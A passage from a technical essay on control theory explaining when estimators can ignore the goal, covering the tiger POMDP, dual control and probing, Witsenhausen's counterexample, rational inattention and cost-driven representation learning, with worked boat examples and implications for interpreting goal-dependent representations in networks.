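On the last step, the agent should open a door at slightly below the break-even belief, because the alternative is to listen, which scores −1 rather than 0. This lowers the thresholds to 0.90 and 0.633. With more steps to come, the agent must also consider how another sound would improve its later decisions. For the game that goes on indefinitely, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best rule is to listen until one side is two sounds ahead and then open the other door. If the penalty is only 20 and the discount is 5% per step, the agent should open a door after a single sound. Its designer would have to change the decision rule but could keep the estimator.

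The same division appears in a maintenance problem that Kreidl works through. An operator has an unreliable sensor and must decide whether to repair a machine that may be faulty. In the last period, the operator should repair it if the probability of a fault is higher than the cost of a repair divided by the cost of running a faulty machine. With costs of 1 and 4, the threshold is 25%. The probability depends on the machine's failure rate and the sensor's record of false alarms and missed faults, but not on either cost.

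### What certainty equivalence offered in addition

A certainty-equivalent controller would do very badly in the tiger problem because it would treat its best guess about the tiger's location as the truth. Someone who knows where the tiger is has no reason to listen, so the controller would open a door at once and, with a penalty of 100, lose 45 on average each time. The control law must depend on the whole distribution, because the agent should listen at a belief of 0.6 and open a door at 0.97, even though the tiger's most probable location is the same.

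In LQG problems the belief is Gaussian, so a mean and a covariance describe it completely, and the control law needs only the mean.

The designer of a POMDP's control law also has to know about the sensors. The LQG control gain did not depend on them, but the recursion for $V_t$ includes the probability of each observation, so a POMDP's control law depends on $O$ as well as on $T$ and $r$. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the agent's hearing from 85% to 65%, the agent had to wait until it had heard five more sounds from one side than from the other, which corresponds to a belief of about 0.957. Changing the goal still does not affect the estimator, but changing the sensors now requires a new control law as well as a new estimator. The control law thus combines the goal with even more of the world model than $K$ did.

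### Memories smaller than the belief

The belief is sufficient for optimal action but not necessary. An agent can play the tiger game optimally without computing a probability. It only needs a counter that adds one for each sound from the left and subtracts one for each sound from the right, and a rule to open a door when the count reaches plus or minus two. Kaelbling and colleagues call such a controller a plan graph.

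This counter has five settings. With a penalty of 20 and the 5% discount, three settings are enough. So the size of the smallest adequate memory can depend on the goal, even though the belief update does not.

Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give general conditions for a memory $z$ that the agent updates from each action and observation. They call it an *information state* if, for every action, $z$ predicts both of the following as well as the full history would:

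- the expected reward
- the probabilities of the next value of $z$

An optimal policy then needs only $z$. The belief meets both conditions for any reward that depends on the state and action. A smaller memory may meet them for one reward but not another. Suppose the boat's sensors also report a second boat, which never affects the first. The full belief covers both boats. An information state can leave out the second boat if the owner only wants to stay at the buoy, but not if the owner wants to follow that boat. Similarly, the recurrent networks that Lambrechts studied gradually lost information about variables that did not matter for good control.

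Sinha and Mahajan also show that a memory meets the second condition if it predicts the next observation as well as the full history would. This requirement is stricter, and a memory that satisfies it would have to include the second boat whatever the owner wanted.

*Predictive-state representations* are built on predictions of this kind. They describe the agent's situation by the probabilities of future observations under various sequences of actions, without mentioning hidden states. For the tiger problem one such probability is enough, the chance $q$ of hearing the tiger on the left at the next listen:

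$$q = 0.85p + 0.15(1-p) = 0.15 + 0.7p.$$

Beliefs of $p$ = 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97 correspond to $q$ = 0.5, 0.745 and 0.829. Since $q$ determines $p$, the agent could set its thresholds on $q$ directly.

A memory that predicts observations may still fail to predict rewards. Suppose a crew leaves a hatch open and no sensor registers the water in the hold. A memory that only predicts sensor readings could lose the fact that the hatch is open, but the owner would still have to pay for the damaged cargo. The condition on reward rules out a memory that loses this information.

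### When the estimator has to keep track of cost

The belief update can ignore the goal because the agent maximises an expected sum. Whatever the agent has already earned or lost adds the same amount to the expected total of every action, so it cannot affect the choice. This is no longer true if the agent instead maximises the worst possible total.

Suppose a boat may be at A, having already incurred a cost of 10, or at B, having incurred none. Going north would add 5 from A and nothing from B. Going south would add nothing from A and 8 from B. If the crew considers only future costs, north has the better worst case, 5 against 8. But the worst total is 15 for north and 10 for south, so the crew should go south. To work this out, the crew needs to know which past cost goes with which position.

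Worst-case controllers often use the set of states that are still possible instead of probabilities. *Approximate Information States for Worst-case Control of Uncertain Systems* (2022) shows that this set is an information state when only the final outcome has a cost. If costs add up along the way, the information state generally has to include the accumulated cost, unless the running costs depend only on the actions, which the controller already knows, according to *On Robust Control of Partially Observed Uncertain Systems with Additive Costs* (2022). The exponential cost that Bensoussan and van Schuppen studied leads to a similar problem, because the exponential of a sum does not split into separate terms for past and future.

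### Large beliefs and rare ones

Exact beliefs are often too large to compute. A world with 20 yes-or-no features has 1,048,576 states, and a belief about it needs a probability for each. Finding the best control law is harder still. With four steps left, even the tiger problem has $3^{15}$ possible plans, or more than 14 million, although only a few are best for at least one belief. In general, finding an optimal policy for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists do not expect an efficient algorithm to exist.

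Engineers can approximate the belief with a large sample of possible states, a method called particle filtering. Sinha and Mahajan say that even this is hard to run on a robot's embedded hardware. They add that the belief requires a model, so an agent that learns without one cannot compute it. Such agents often use a short window of recent observations instead, which is generally not an information state. For example, a tiger agent that remembered only its last two sounds could not distinguish right, left, left from left, left. It would open the right-hand door in both cases. In the first case, however, its belief that the tiger is behind the left-hand door should be only 0.85, and opening the right-hand door loses 6.5 on average when the penalty is 100.

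The goal also affects which beliefs an agent reaches. Starting from 0.5, an agent that plays optimally with a penalty of 100 only ever has beliefs of 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97. With a penalty of 20, it opens a door earlier and never reaches 0.03 or 0.97. An estimator that applies Bayes' rule would still be correct at those two beliefs, but one learned from experience might not be, since mistakes there would never have reduced the agent's reward. If the penalty then rose from 20 to 100, the agent might need to relearn part of its estimator as well as its decision rule.

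## Actions that also gather information

The tiger agent gives up some reward to listen because what it hears improves its later choice of door. Ordinary actions can also provide information. Turning a boat shows how it handles, and moving it closer to the buoy may give a clearer sonar reading. Feldbaum's *Dual control theory. I* (1960) introduced *dual control*, in which the same actions have to steer a system and yield information about it.

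An action has a *dual effect* if it changes future uncertainty as well as the future state. Formally, let $\Sigma_k$ be the covariance of the state estimation error, given all readings and actions up to step $k$. The control has no dual effect of second order if $\Sigma_k$ does not depend on past actions. LQG problems meet this condition because the actions cancel out of the error equation.

A small change to the sensor is enough to break the separation principle. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) gives an example with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise in which the sensor error has variance $1 + x^2$, so a boat's sonar would get less accurate with distance from the buoy. Before the next reading, the variance of the boat's position is 2 whatever the crew does. If the boat stays at the buoy, the reading lowers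 this variance to 0.67. If it moves 2 metres away, the reading lowers it only to 1.43.

### A thruster that may run backwards

Suppose a boat is 2 metres from its buoy and the crew does not know which way a new thruster pushes. The next position is $x' = x + bu$, where $b$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The crew sees $x$ exactly, and the cost is the sum of the next two squared positions. The unknown $b$ counts as part of the state because it affects the next position.

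A certainty-equivalent controller replaces $b$ with its mean, which is zero. If $b$ were zero, thrust would have no effect, so the controller leaves the thruster off if there is even a slight penalty for using fuel. The boat stays where it is, the crew learns nothing about $b$, and the cost is $4 + 4 = 8$.

Now suppose the crew tries a thrust of 0.1. The boat moves to 2.1 or 1.9 metres, which reveals $b$, and the next thrust takes it exactly to the buoy. The expected cost is $\tfrac{1}{2}(2.1^2 + 1.9^2) = 4.01$. A first thrust of $u$ makes the expected cost of the first step $4 + u^2$, so a smaller probe brings the cost closer to 4, and no policy can go below 4. With gusts, the crew could not tell the effect of a tiny thrust from that of the wind.

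If only the next position counts, the same probe raises the expected cost from 4 to 4.01, and the crew learns $b$ too late to use it. A crew with this cost should leave the thruster off. The two crews start with the same belief and would update it by the same rule, but only one of them finds out which way the thruster pushes, only because their costs differ.

*Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) studies a controller that has to track an unknown best operating point. The paper splits the expected tracking cost into the squared distance from the predicted best point and the remaining uncertainty about where that point is. Minimising the total therefore rewards informative actions, so the controller doesn't need a separate reward for learning.

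In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) simulated a two-step problem of this kind. The state started at zero and followed $x' = 0.7x + bu + 3.5$ plus noise, where $b$ had mean zero and variance 0.5. Under certainty equivalence, the first action was zero and the average loss was 24.10. The best first action was 1.67, which reduced the average loss to 17.60.

Uncertainty can also be a reason to do less. Say the crew is 80% sure that $b = +1$, so the mean of $b$ is 0.6, and only one step remains. A certainty-equivalent controller applies $u = -x/0.6$, which would take the boat to the buoy if $b$ were 0.6. The expected cost is $1.78x^2$, worse than the $x^2$ for doing nothing. The best action is $u = -0.6x$, with an expected cost of $0.64x^2$. Bar-Shalom and Tse call this effect caution. The best first action was smaller than the certainty-equivalent one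 in five of their seven test cases and larger in the other two.

A controller can also delay probing the system. In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) derived a controller that guards against the worst case when the effect of thrust, including its sign, is unknown. In a simulation of an unstable system, the controller did nothing for three steps because exploration was not yet worthwhile. It then randomised its action for one step and quickly learned the missing parameters. Once it has enough data, this controller becomes certainty equivalent.

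Exact solutions to dual control problems are rare. In *Dual control of a first-order system with two possible gains* (1989), Bernhardsson computed the control law for a noisy system with one state variable. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the general problem as practically unsolvable in most cases.

### When a controller can ignore the dual effect

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, linked the dual effect to certainty equivalence. Their theorem requires the following conditions:

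- The dynamics are linear, with known matrices.
- The disturbances average zero, are uncorrelated from one step to the next and are independent of the sensor errors.
- The cost is quadratic, and every action has a positive cost.
- A single controller has access to all past readings and actions.

The theorem allows nonlinear sensors. Under its conditions, certainty equivalence holds for every such cost if and only if the control has no dual effect of second order.

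Derpich and Yüksel confirm that the certainty-equivalent controller is optimal when there is no dual effect, but they found an error in the proof of the converse and constructed a counterexample. In the boat example, suppose the crew's first estimate puts the boat at the buoy and the sonar returns nothing at first. The next reading shows only which side of the buoy the boat is on. Pushing the boat east would make that reading less informative, because the crew would already expect the boat to be east of the buoy. The action therefore affects future uncertainty, which is a dual effect. But the reading is most informative if the crew doesn't push the boat at all, and that is also the certainty-equivalent choice.

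Derpich and Yüksel weaken the original condition. They require only that past policies not affect the average size of the estimation errors within some set of policies that contains an optimal one and the certainty-equivalent one. Suppose a sonar is perfect within 50 metres of the buoy and noisy beyond that. If gusts are bounded and no sensible policy lets the boat drift beyond 50 metres, the crew can ignore the dual effect of policies that do.

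An action can also yield information that does not lower the expected future cost. In *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) studied a control problem with an unknown gain of mean $m$ and variance $P$. A larger action reduces $P$ more, so there is always a dual effect. Certainty equivalence can still be optimal at a given step if the expected future cost does not depend on the action. This would happen if the future cost were $m^2 + P$, the average squared gain. A reading lowers $P$ but raises $m^2$ by the same amount on average, so probing would have no benefit.

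The 1974 theorem does not apply to the boat with the uncertain thruster. The boat's dynamics multiply the action by an unknown part of the state, so they are not linear.

### How much certainty equivalence loses

For many problems the loss is small. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, proved an upper bound on this loss for POMDPs in which costs and dynamics change smoothly with the state. If these changes are at most proportional to the change in the state, then for a fixed number of steps the bound is proportional to the largest expected estimation error. A crew whose sonar is always accurate to a few centimetres therefore has little to gain from probing. The bound gives less assurance about the thruster, because an estimate of zero is off by 1 whichever way the thruster pushes. Bozkurt and colleagues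 also warn against certainty equivalence where, as in the tiger problem, an agent can give up some reward to learn the state.

Small losses at each step can add up. Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, analysed a system with one state variable whose sensor signal is proportional to the action times the state. When the estimate is close to zero, the certainty-equivalent action is small too, and the reading contains almost no information. How much this matters depends on

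$$q = \frac{A^2K^2C^2\bar\Sigma^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\bar\Sigma$ is the variance of the state without any readings and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the sensor noise. They compared each policy with the best sequence of actions fixed in advance:

- If $q$ is small enough, no policy can save more than a constant amount, however long the run.
- In an intermediate range, a policy that occasionally probes saves an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the run. Certainty equivalence still saves only a constant amount.
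- If $q$ is large enough, certainty equivalence also achieves savings that grow with the length of the run.

The control gain $K$ appears in $q$ and depends on the cost, so two owners with the same boat and sensor could be in different ranges because they want different things.

### The goal chooses the data

The cost function still does not enter the belief update. But the policy determines the actions, so the goal affects which history the estimator receives.

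This matters more for an agent that has to learn its dynamics as well as its current state. Suppose a crew can see its position $x$ and always orders $u = -0.618x$, the best thrust in the earlier example with $A = B = Q = R = 1$. Apart from gusts, the boat's next position is

$$x' = (A - 0.618B)x = 0.382x.$$

A model with $A = 1.618$ and $B = 2$ predicts the same movement, so no amount of data from this policy can distinguish the two models. If the price of fuel rises, the owner might consider a gentler gain of 0.3. With that gain, the real boat would get 30% closer to the buoy at each step, but the wrong model predicts that it would drift slowly away. The wrong model is therefore accurate under the policy for the old goal but not under a policy that a new goal might require.

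*Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) notes that near-optimal control does not provide enough information to identify the dynamics in linear-quadratic problems. With varied data, however, certainty equivalence, which treats the learned model as correct, can work very well. For a model learned from $N$ runs with random actions, *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) gives a bound on the controller's excess cost that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, which matches the best possible rate up to a constant factor.

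For learned world models more generally, *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) proposes that passively collecting more data may help only to the extent that the data happens to cover the relevant states and the consequences of actions there. In its experiments, most ways of collecting data stopped improving the model long before it could simulate the target task faithfully. So even if an agent stores its world model separately from its goal, what the model fails to learn may still depend on that goal.

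### Two crews without a shared log

In the cases discussed so far, a single controller gathers information for its own later use. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen showed that actions can also carry messages between controllers, and that this can make linear control laws suboptimal even when, as in an LQG problem, the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. Corva distinguishes this communication from the dual effect because it arises when two controllers cannot share what they know.

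Suppose two crews work successive shifts. The first sees the boat's exact signed distance from the buoy, which has mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 metres. It can move the boat, with a penalty of $k^2$ times the square of the distance moved, where $k = 0.2$. The second crew gets one sonar reading, with an error of standard deviation 1 metre, and can then move the boat without penalty. The square of the boat's final distance from the buoy is added to the first crew's penalty. If the crews shared a log, the total penalty would be zero, because the first crew could leave the boat alone and the second would know exactly how far to move it.

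Without a shared log, the best pair of linear laws has a total cost of 0.96. The first crew either does almost nothing, so the second crew's sonar error remains, or spends fuel to bring the boat almost all the way to the buoy. But the crews could agree that the first will always leave the boat exactly 5 metres east or exactly 5 metres west, on whichever side it started. The fuel cost is then about 0.40. The boat's position now works as a message to the second crew, which only has to tell east from west to know exactly where the boat is, and its sonar is almost always accurate enough for that.

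Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, worked out exactly when linear laws are optimal. If the standard deviation of the starting distance is at most half that of the sonar error, linear laws are optimal at any fuel price. In the example above, they become optimal only when $k$ reaches about 1.98, which makes fuel almost a hundred times more expensive. Below this boundary, the first crew's best law is nonlinear, and no finite set of polynomial pieces can describe it exactly. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, also found numerically that linear laws are best for some parameters and nonlinear ones for others.

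*A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) extends the problem to a chain of controllers. The first sees the state exactly, and each later one sees only a noisy version of what its predecessor produced. A controller in the middle has to decode the incoming signal, then use a single action both to regulate the state and to signal the next controller. Even with only linear signals, a three-stage example had three local minima, and which of them was best switched at two values of the initial variance.

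The parts of a neural network also receive different information, since each gets only what other parts pass to it. One part's output could therefore both advance the computation and carry a message, and researchers might not be able to label it as either an estimate or an action. This is only an analogy. Training adjusts all the parts together, most networks add no noise between layers when they run, and many designs give later layers direct access to earlier activations. If the second crew's sonar were perfect, the first crew would have no reason to send a signal. Such mixed roles seem more likely where parts communicate through a narrow or noisy channel, or where an agent with a short memory can leave marks in its surroundings and read them later.

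## When what is worth knowing depends on the goal

In LQG control, the estimator does not need to depend on the goal because the same estimate minimises the error however the variables are weighted. Improving accuracy in one variable never requires giving up accuracy in another. An agent with limited attention or memory does face that trade-off, and the best balance depends on how much each error matters for the goal.

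### Attention as a limited resource

Economists study this problem under the name *rational inattention*. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) considers agents whose actions can depend on observations only through a channel of limited capacity. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews a version in which all information is available but takes effort to process, so the agent chooses what to take in and how precisely.

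The usual measure is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the state. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. For a Gaussian variable, each bit divides the error variance by four.

Suppose the boat's east-west position $x_1$ and its north-south position $x_2$ are independent, each with a variance of 1. Rocks lie to the east and west, so an error in $x_1$ costs nine times as much as one in $x_2$. Fulton (2017), in *Mechanics of linear quadratic Gaussian rational inattention tracking problems*, treats problems of this kind as a choice of which uncertainty to keep. If $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the error variances that remain and the crew can process $b$ bits, it has to minimise

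$$9\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{\sigma_2^2} \le b, \qquad \sigma_1^2, \sigma_2^2 \le 1.$$

The limit on bits fixes the product of the two variances at $4^{-b}$. The best split would make the weighted errors equal, $9\sigma_1^2 = \sigma_2^2$. With 1 bit, this would require $\sigma_2^2 = 1.5$, which is more than the initial variance of 1. So the whole bit goes to $x_1$, and the variances are 0.25 and 1. The crew should ignore $x_2$ until it can process about 1.58 bits. With 2 bits, the variances are 0.083 and 0.75, and 1.79 of the 2 bits still go to $x_1$.

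If the rocks lay to the north and south instead, the weights would swap and so would the errors. The boat and the sensors would be the same, but the crew would know different things about the boat's position. A new control law alone could not adapt the first crew to the new goal. Its one bit would still describe $x_1$, so its loss would be $9 \times 1 + 0.25 = 9.25$, compared with 3.25 for a crew that had used its bit on $x_2$ and 10 for a crew that knew nothing.

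The best quantity to track may be one that an engineer would not list. Fulton recalls an example in which the agent only needs the sum of several independent variables. Suppose a reef runs diagonally, so that only $x_1 + x_2$ matters. Using one bit to encode the sum reduces its error variance from 2 to 0.5, whereas using half a bit for each position would reduce it only to 1. When the bit encodes the sum, each position has an error variance of 0.625, and the two errors have a correlation of −0.6. If the boat is further east than the crew thinks, it is probably also further south. A researcher who probed for the east-west position would find a poor estimate, and might not think to look for the sum.

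Instead of a fixed limit, the agent may face a penalty $\lambda$ per bit. The best error variance for a variable with weight $w$ is then $\lambda/(2w\ln 2)$, or the initial variance if that is smaller. If the owner doubles both weights, both error variances halve. This change of scale would have no effect in ordinary LQG control, but here it changes how much the agent perceives. Maćkowiak and colleagues list among the theory's predictions that actions respond more closely to the state when the stakes are higher.

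Gaussian errors are not always optimal. Sims (2005), in *Rational Inattention*, notes that they can be when the problem is linear-quadratic, but that economists had often assumed them in other cases too. With other costs, according to Maćkowiak and colleagues, an agent often does best to consider only a few actions. For example, a shop that could charge any price may alternate between a regular price and a sale price.

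### What survives in LQG control

In *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information*, Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter (2015) modified the LQG problem to find the controller that passes as little information as possible from the state to the actions while keeping the expected control cost below a limit $D$. The best controller has three stages: a linear sensor with Gaussian noise, a Kalman filter and a certainty-equivalent control law. In their main model the controller could see the state exactly, so the "sensor" may be only a computation that discards information.

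An engineer designs the stages in this order:

1. Compute the control gain $K$ from the usual Riccati equation, as if the state were visible.
2. Compute $\Theta = K^\top MK$, the weight that the LQG proof put on estimation errors. Then choose the sensor matrices $C$ and $V$ that need the fewest bits to keep the weighted error within the limit.
3. Compute the filter gain $L$ for that sensor.

$Q$ and $R$ now affect $L$ too, because they determine $K$, which determines $\Theta$, which determines the sensor. Once the sensor is fixed, someone could still design the filter without knowing the goal. So whether the estimator is independent of the goal depends on whether the sensor counts as part of the estimator. This is easy to decide in a ship but harder in a network, where the same layers may both select information and combine it over time.

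The two-signal example fits this scheme. If $A$, $B$ and $R$ are identity matrices and $Q$ has weights 9 and 1, then over a long run $\Theta$ also has weights 9 and 1. But the best allocation of bits would differ from the one above, because uncertainty carries over from one step to the next.

Tanaka and colleagues worked through a system with four state variables and randomly generated dynamics.

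| Allowed control cost $D$ | Bits needed per step | Combinations of state variables that the sensor measures |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 6.133 | 3 |
| 40 | 3.266 | 2 |
| 80 | 1.602 | 1 |

As the limit on cost loosens, the sensor stops measuring whole directions of the state instead of measuring all of them slightly less accurately. But no controller can stabilise this system with fewer than 1.169 bits per step. That minimum depends only on how fast the unstable directions grow, not on the size of the disturbances or the cost. For the one-dimensional boat whose distance grows by 20% a step, the minimum is $\log_2 1.2$, or about 0.26 bits per step. So every goal that requires the boat to stay under control requires some information.

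Miao, Wu and Young (2022), in *Multivariate Rational Inattention*, also use three steps to solve LQG problems with several variables, without strong assumptions about the form of the signals. In three economic models, some of their results differed qualitatively from earlier ones. *Rationally inattentive control of Markov processes* (2015) applies rational inattention beyond linear systems and shows that letting the agent choose its information turns the task into a convex optimisation problem, though one with infinitely many dimensions.

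### Controllers with fewer variables than the system

A standard LQG controller stores as many variables as the system has. This is impractical for very large systems, so engineers may look for the best controller of a smaller size. In 1984, David Hyland and Dennis Bernstein published the *optimal projection equations*, which such a controller must satisfy. Two of the four are modified versions of the Riccati equations for control and filtering. The other two determine a projection matrix, which selects the combinations of state variables that the controller keeps.

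The projection couples the equations, so an engineer can no longer compute the filter without the cost weights $Q$ and $R$, or the control law without the noise statistics. The coupled equations may also have several solutions. If the controller has as many states as the system, the projection becomes the identity matrix and the Riccati equations separate again.

In the simplest case, a crew sees both positions exactly but can pass only one weighted sum of them to the thruster controls. If the error weights are 9 and 1, the crew should pass $x_1$, for a loss of 1. Passing $x_2$ would give a loss of 9, and any mixture would give a loss in between. The best sum to pass therefore depends on the goal.

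This argument holds only for weighted sums. Without that restriction, a crew could interleave the digits of both positions in one long number, and the controls could separate them again. The number of variables limits what a linear controller can remember, but the limit for a nonlinear one also depends on precision and noise. The number of units in a network is therefore a poor measure of its capacity.

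### Estimates that lean toward the costly case

The exponential cost that Bensoussan and van Schuppen studied makes the filter depend on the goal even if memory and attention are unlimited. Peter Whittle worked out the theory, known as *risk-sensitive control*, for linear systems. The controller minimises the expected value of $e^{\theta J/2}$, where $J$ is the total quadratic cost and a positive $\theta$ makes the controller averse to risk.

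In one dimension, let $S$ be the variance of the prediction's error. An ordinary Kalman filter's certainty after a reading, measured as one over the error variance, is $1/S + C^2/V$. The risk-sensitive filter subtracts a term that depends on the cost:

$$\frac{1}{s^2} = \frac{1}{S} + \frac{C^2}{V} - \theta Q.$$

A higher $Q$ makes the filter behave as if its estimate $\hat x$ were less certain, so it gives later readings more weight. Costs already incurred also shift the estimate away from the buoy.

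Before acting, the controller has to allow for future costs as well. Suppose these are $\Pi x^2$ from position $x$. Multiplying the filter's bell curve by $e^{\theta\Pi x^2/2}$ gives another bell curve with its peak at

$$\check x = \frac{\hat x}{1 - \theta\Pi s^2}.$$

Whittle showed that a form of certainty equivalence still holds, in which the best action is the one that would be best if $\check x$ were the true state. With $\theta = 0.2$, $\Pi = 1$ and $s^2 = 1$, a filter estimate of 5 metres becomes 6.25 metres. If $s^2$ is 4, it becomes 25 metres. At $s^2 = 5$ the formula breaks down, because the expected exponential cost is infinite. A negative $\theta$, which expresses a taste for risk, moves the estimate toward the buoy instead.

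The number 6.25 in such a controller combines a belief with a goal, and a change in $\theta$ or $Q$ would alter it even with the same readings. A researcher who found the number might mistake it for evidence that the controller's world model was inaccurate.

### Testing for payoff-dependent perception

Suppose a person has to say which of two equally likely pictures is on a screen and earns $u$ for a correct answer. If attention has a price $\lambda$ per unit of mutual information (measured with natural logarithms), the choice formula in Maćkowiak and colleagues' review gives the probability of a correct answer as

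$$\frac{e^{u/\lambda}}{1 + e^{u/\lambda}}.$$

Someone who is right 73% of the time should therefore be right 88% of the time if the reward doubles. If perception were fixed, a larger reward would not change accuracy, because the best answer to a given impression would stay the same. An experiment can tell these two cases apart by varying the reward while keeping the pictures the same.

Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, propose a stronger dependence. In their account, an agent's goal defines its states, and the agent need not distinguish between experiences it finds equally desirable. They illustrate this with data from rats that smelled one of three odours and then poked their noses into a left or right well for sugar water. Two of the odours indicated which well would give sugar water, and the third indicated that either would. In each block of trials,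 one well gave the sugar water sooner or gave more of it, but no cue indicated which well this was.

Amir and colleagues fitted a goal to each rat's choices, with weights on the amount, the delay and the side. They compared these weights with ones fitted to simulated rats that chose at random. The real rats had significantly larger weights on large amounts and short delays, but not on either side. The fitted goals also matched the real rats' behaviour better than they matched the simulated behaviour ($p < 10^{-4}$).

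This is good evidence about what the rats preferred, but it is not evidence that payoffs changed their perception, because the analysis inferred goals from choices and did not measure how well the rats could tell the odours apart. A rat could perceive everything the same way under every goal and still choose the well with more sugar water.

### Models learned from cost alone

In *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning*, Achille and Soatto (2017) aim for a representation that depends on the task, containing all and only the information needed for control. A robot's camera, for example, may deliver millions of pixels, most of which have no bearing on where to steer.

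They call a representation $x$ of the data $y$ *sufficient* if it predicts the task variable $z$ as well as the data do. It is *minimal* if no sufficient representation contains less information about the data. A *nuisance* $n$ is anything that affects the data but is unrelated to the task, such as the weather in a photograph of the buoy. For a sufficient representation, they give the bound

$$I(x;n) \le I(x;y) - I(y;z),$$

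where $I$ is mutual information. Suppose an image contains 3 bits about the boat's distance from the buoy, and a network keeps these along with 5 other bits about the image. At most 5 bits can then concern the clouds. If the network keeps only the 3 relevant bits, it retains nothing about the clouds.

Like an information state, a representation that is sufficient for predicting the control cost is enough for optimal control, as Achille and Soatto prove.

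Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in Part I of *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, studied whether an agent can learn such a representation without ever predicting an observation. Their method has four steps:

1. Take random actions and record the readings, actions and costs.
2. Fit a quadratic function of the history $h$ that predicts the cost summed over several steps.
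3. Write this function as $|Mh|^2$ plus a constant, and use $z = Mh$ as the estimate of the state.
4. Fit the dynamics and the cost of a single step in terms of $z$, then compute the control gain from the Riccati equation.

Summing the cost over several steps matters because later costs can depend on variables that the present cost does not. If a boat's cost is its squared position $p^2$, the present cost does not depend on its speed $v$, but the next cost is $(p + v)^2$, which does.

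Tian and colleagues proved that the method comes close to the best possible controller. In problems with a fixed number of steps, one part of the excess cost shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ practice runs. Another part, due to the first few steps, shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, because the random actions have not yet moved the state in every direction. Part II of *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers runs of unlimited length. There the method needs only one training run of $T$ steps, and the excess cost shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, apart from slowly growing factors.

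Their guarantees require a system that settles down without control, and actions that can influence every direction of the state. They also require *cost observability*, meaning that every nonzero state eventually produces a cost when there is no noise or control. A second boat that never affected the owner's cost would violate this condition, and the fitted function would not represent that boat.

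When the condition holds, the method recovers all the information in the Kalman estimate, whatever the cost function. But the cost function affects how the representation stores that information, because the squared length of $z$ has to predict the summed cost. If the cost has weights 9 and 1, the representation stretches the first position by a factor of three. A linear probe could undo the stretching and read either position, but the scale of the estimator's output now reflects the weights, which an engineer would expect to find in the cost function.

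Learning from cost also has a drawback. Part II finds that its errors shrink with more data at the same rate as those of common methods that predict observations, but grow faster with the size of the system. The learner receives only one number at each step, whereas the other methods learn from all the readings.

### Correct costs from misaligned coordinates

Part II also analyses a method modelled on MuZero, a game-playing program that matched the superhuman AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. MuZero learns its dynamics model implicitly, by predicting costs (or rewards) at future states that the model generates.

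Cost alone does not determine the coordinates of these states, because rotating $z$ changes neither its length nor the predicted cost. If an algorithm learns the present state from present costs and the next state from next-step costs, the two states' coordinates may be rotated or reflected relative to each other. Tian and colleagues call this *coordinate misalignment*.

For example, suppose the cost is the squared length of $z$. At each step the first coordinate falls by half and the second by a tenth. Starting from $(10, 0)$, the next states are $(5, 0)$ and $(2.5, 0)$, with costs of 25 and 6.25. Consider a learned model that also swaps the coordinates at every step. Its first prediction is $(0, 5)$, which has the correct cost of 25, but its second is $(4.5, 0)$, which has a cost of 20.25 instead of 6.25. The model predicts the next cost correctly from any starting state, but it can't be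 relied on to plan further ahead.

The algorithm in Part II corrects the mismatch by fitting a matrix that lines up the two sets of coordinates. MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead. Accurate cost predictions are therefore better evidence of a usable world model if they extend over several steps.

### How much capacity matters

These results suggest that when a network has little spare capacity, its estimator will depend on its goal. Someone who overwrote the goal in such a network might find that it had never represented the information the new goal required, but the estimator would contain evidence about the old goal. In the two-signal example with 2 bits, the errors differ by a factor of nine, and an observer could infer the ratio of the weights from this. With 1 bit, the observer could infer only that the ratio is at least four. The observer would also have to know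 how variable each signal was, because rationally inattentive agents pay more attention to signals that vary more.

The obvious objection is that modern networks are large. The table extends the two-signal example to show what happens if the weights swap but the crew still tracks what mattered for the old goal.

| Capacity (bits) | Error in $x_1$ | Error in $x_2$ | Loss under the old goal | Loss after the weights swap |
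|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 3.25 | 9.25 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 6.83 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.19 | 0.375 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.027 |

With 10 bits, the old representation works almost perfectly for the new goal, although its errors still differ by a factor of nine. With more capacity, the representation still depends on the goal, but this dependence hurts performance less.

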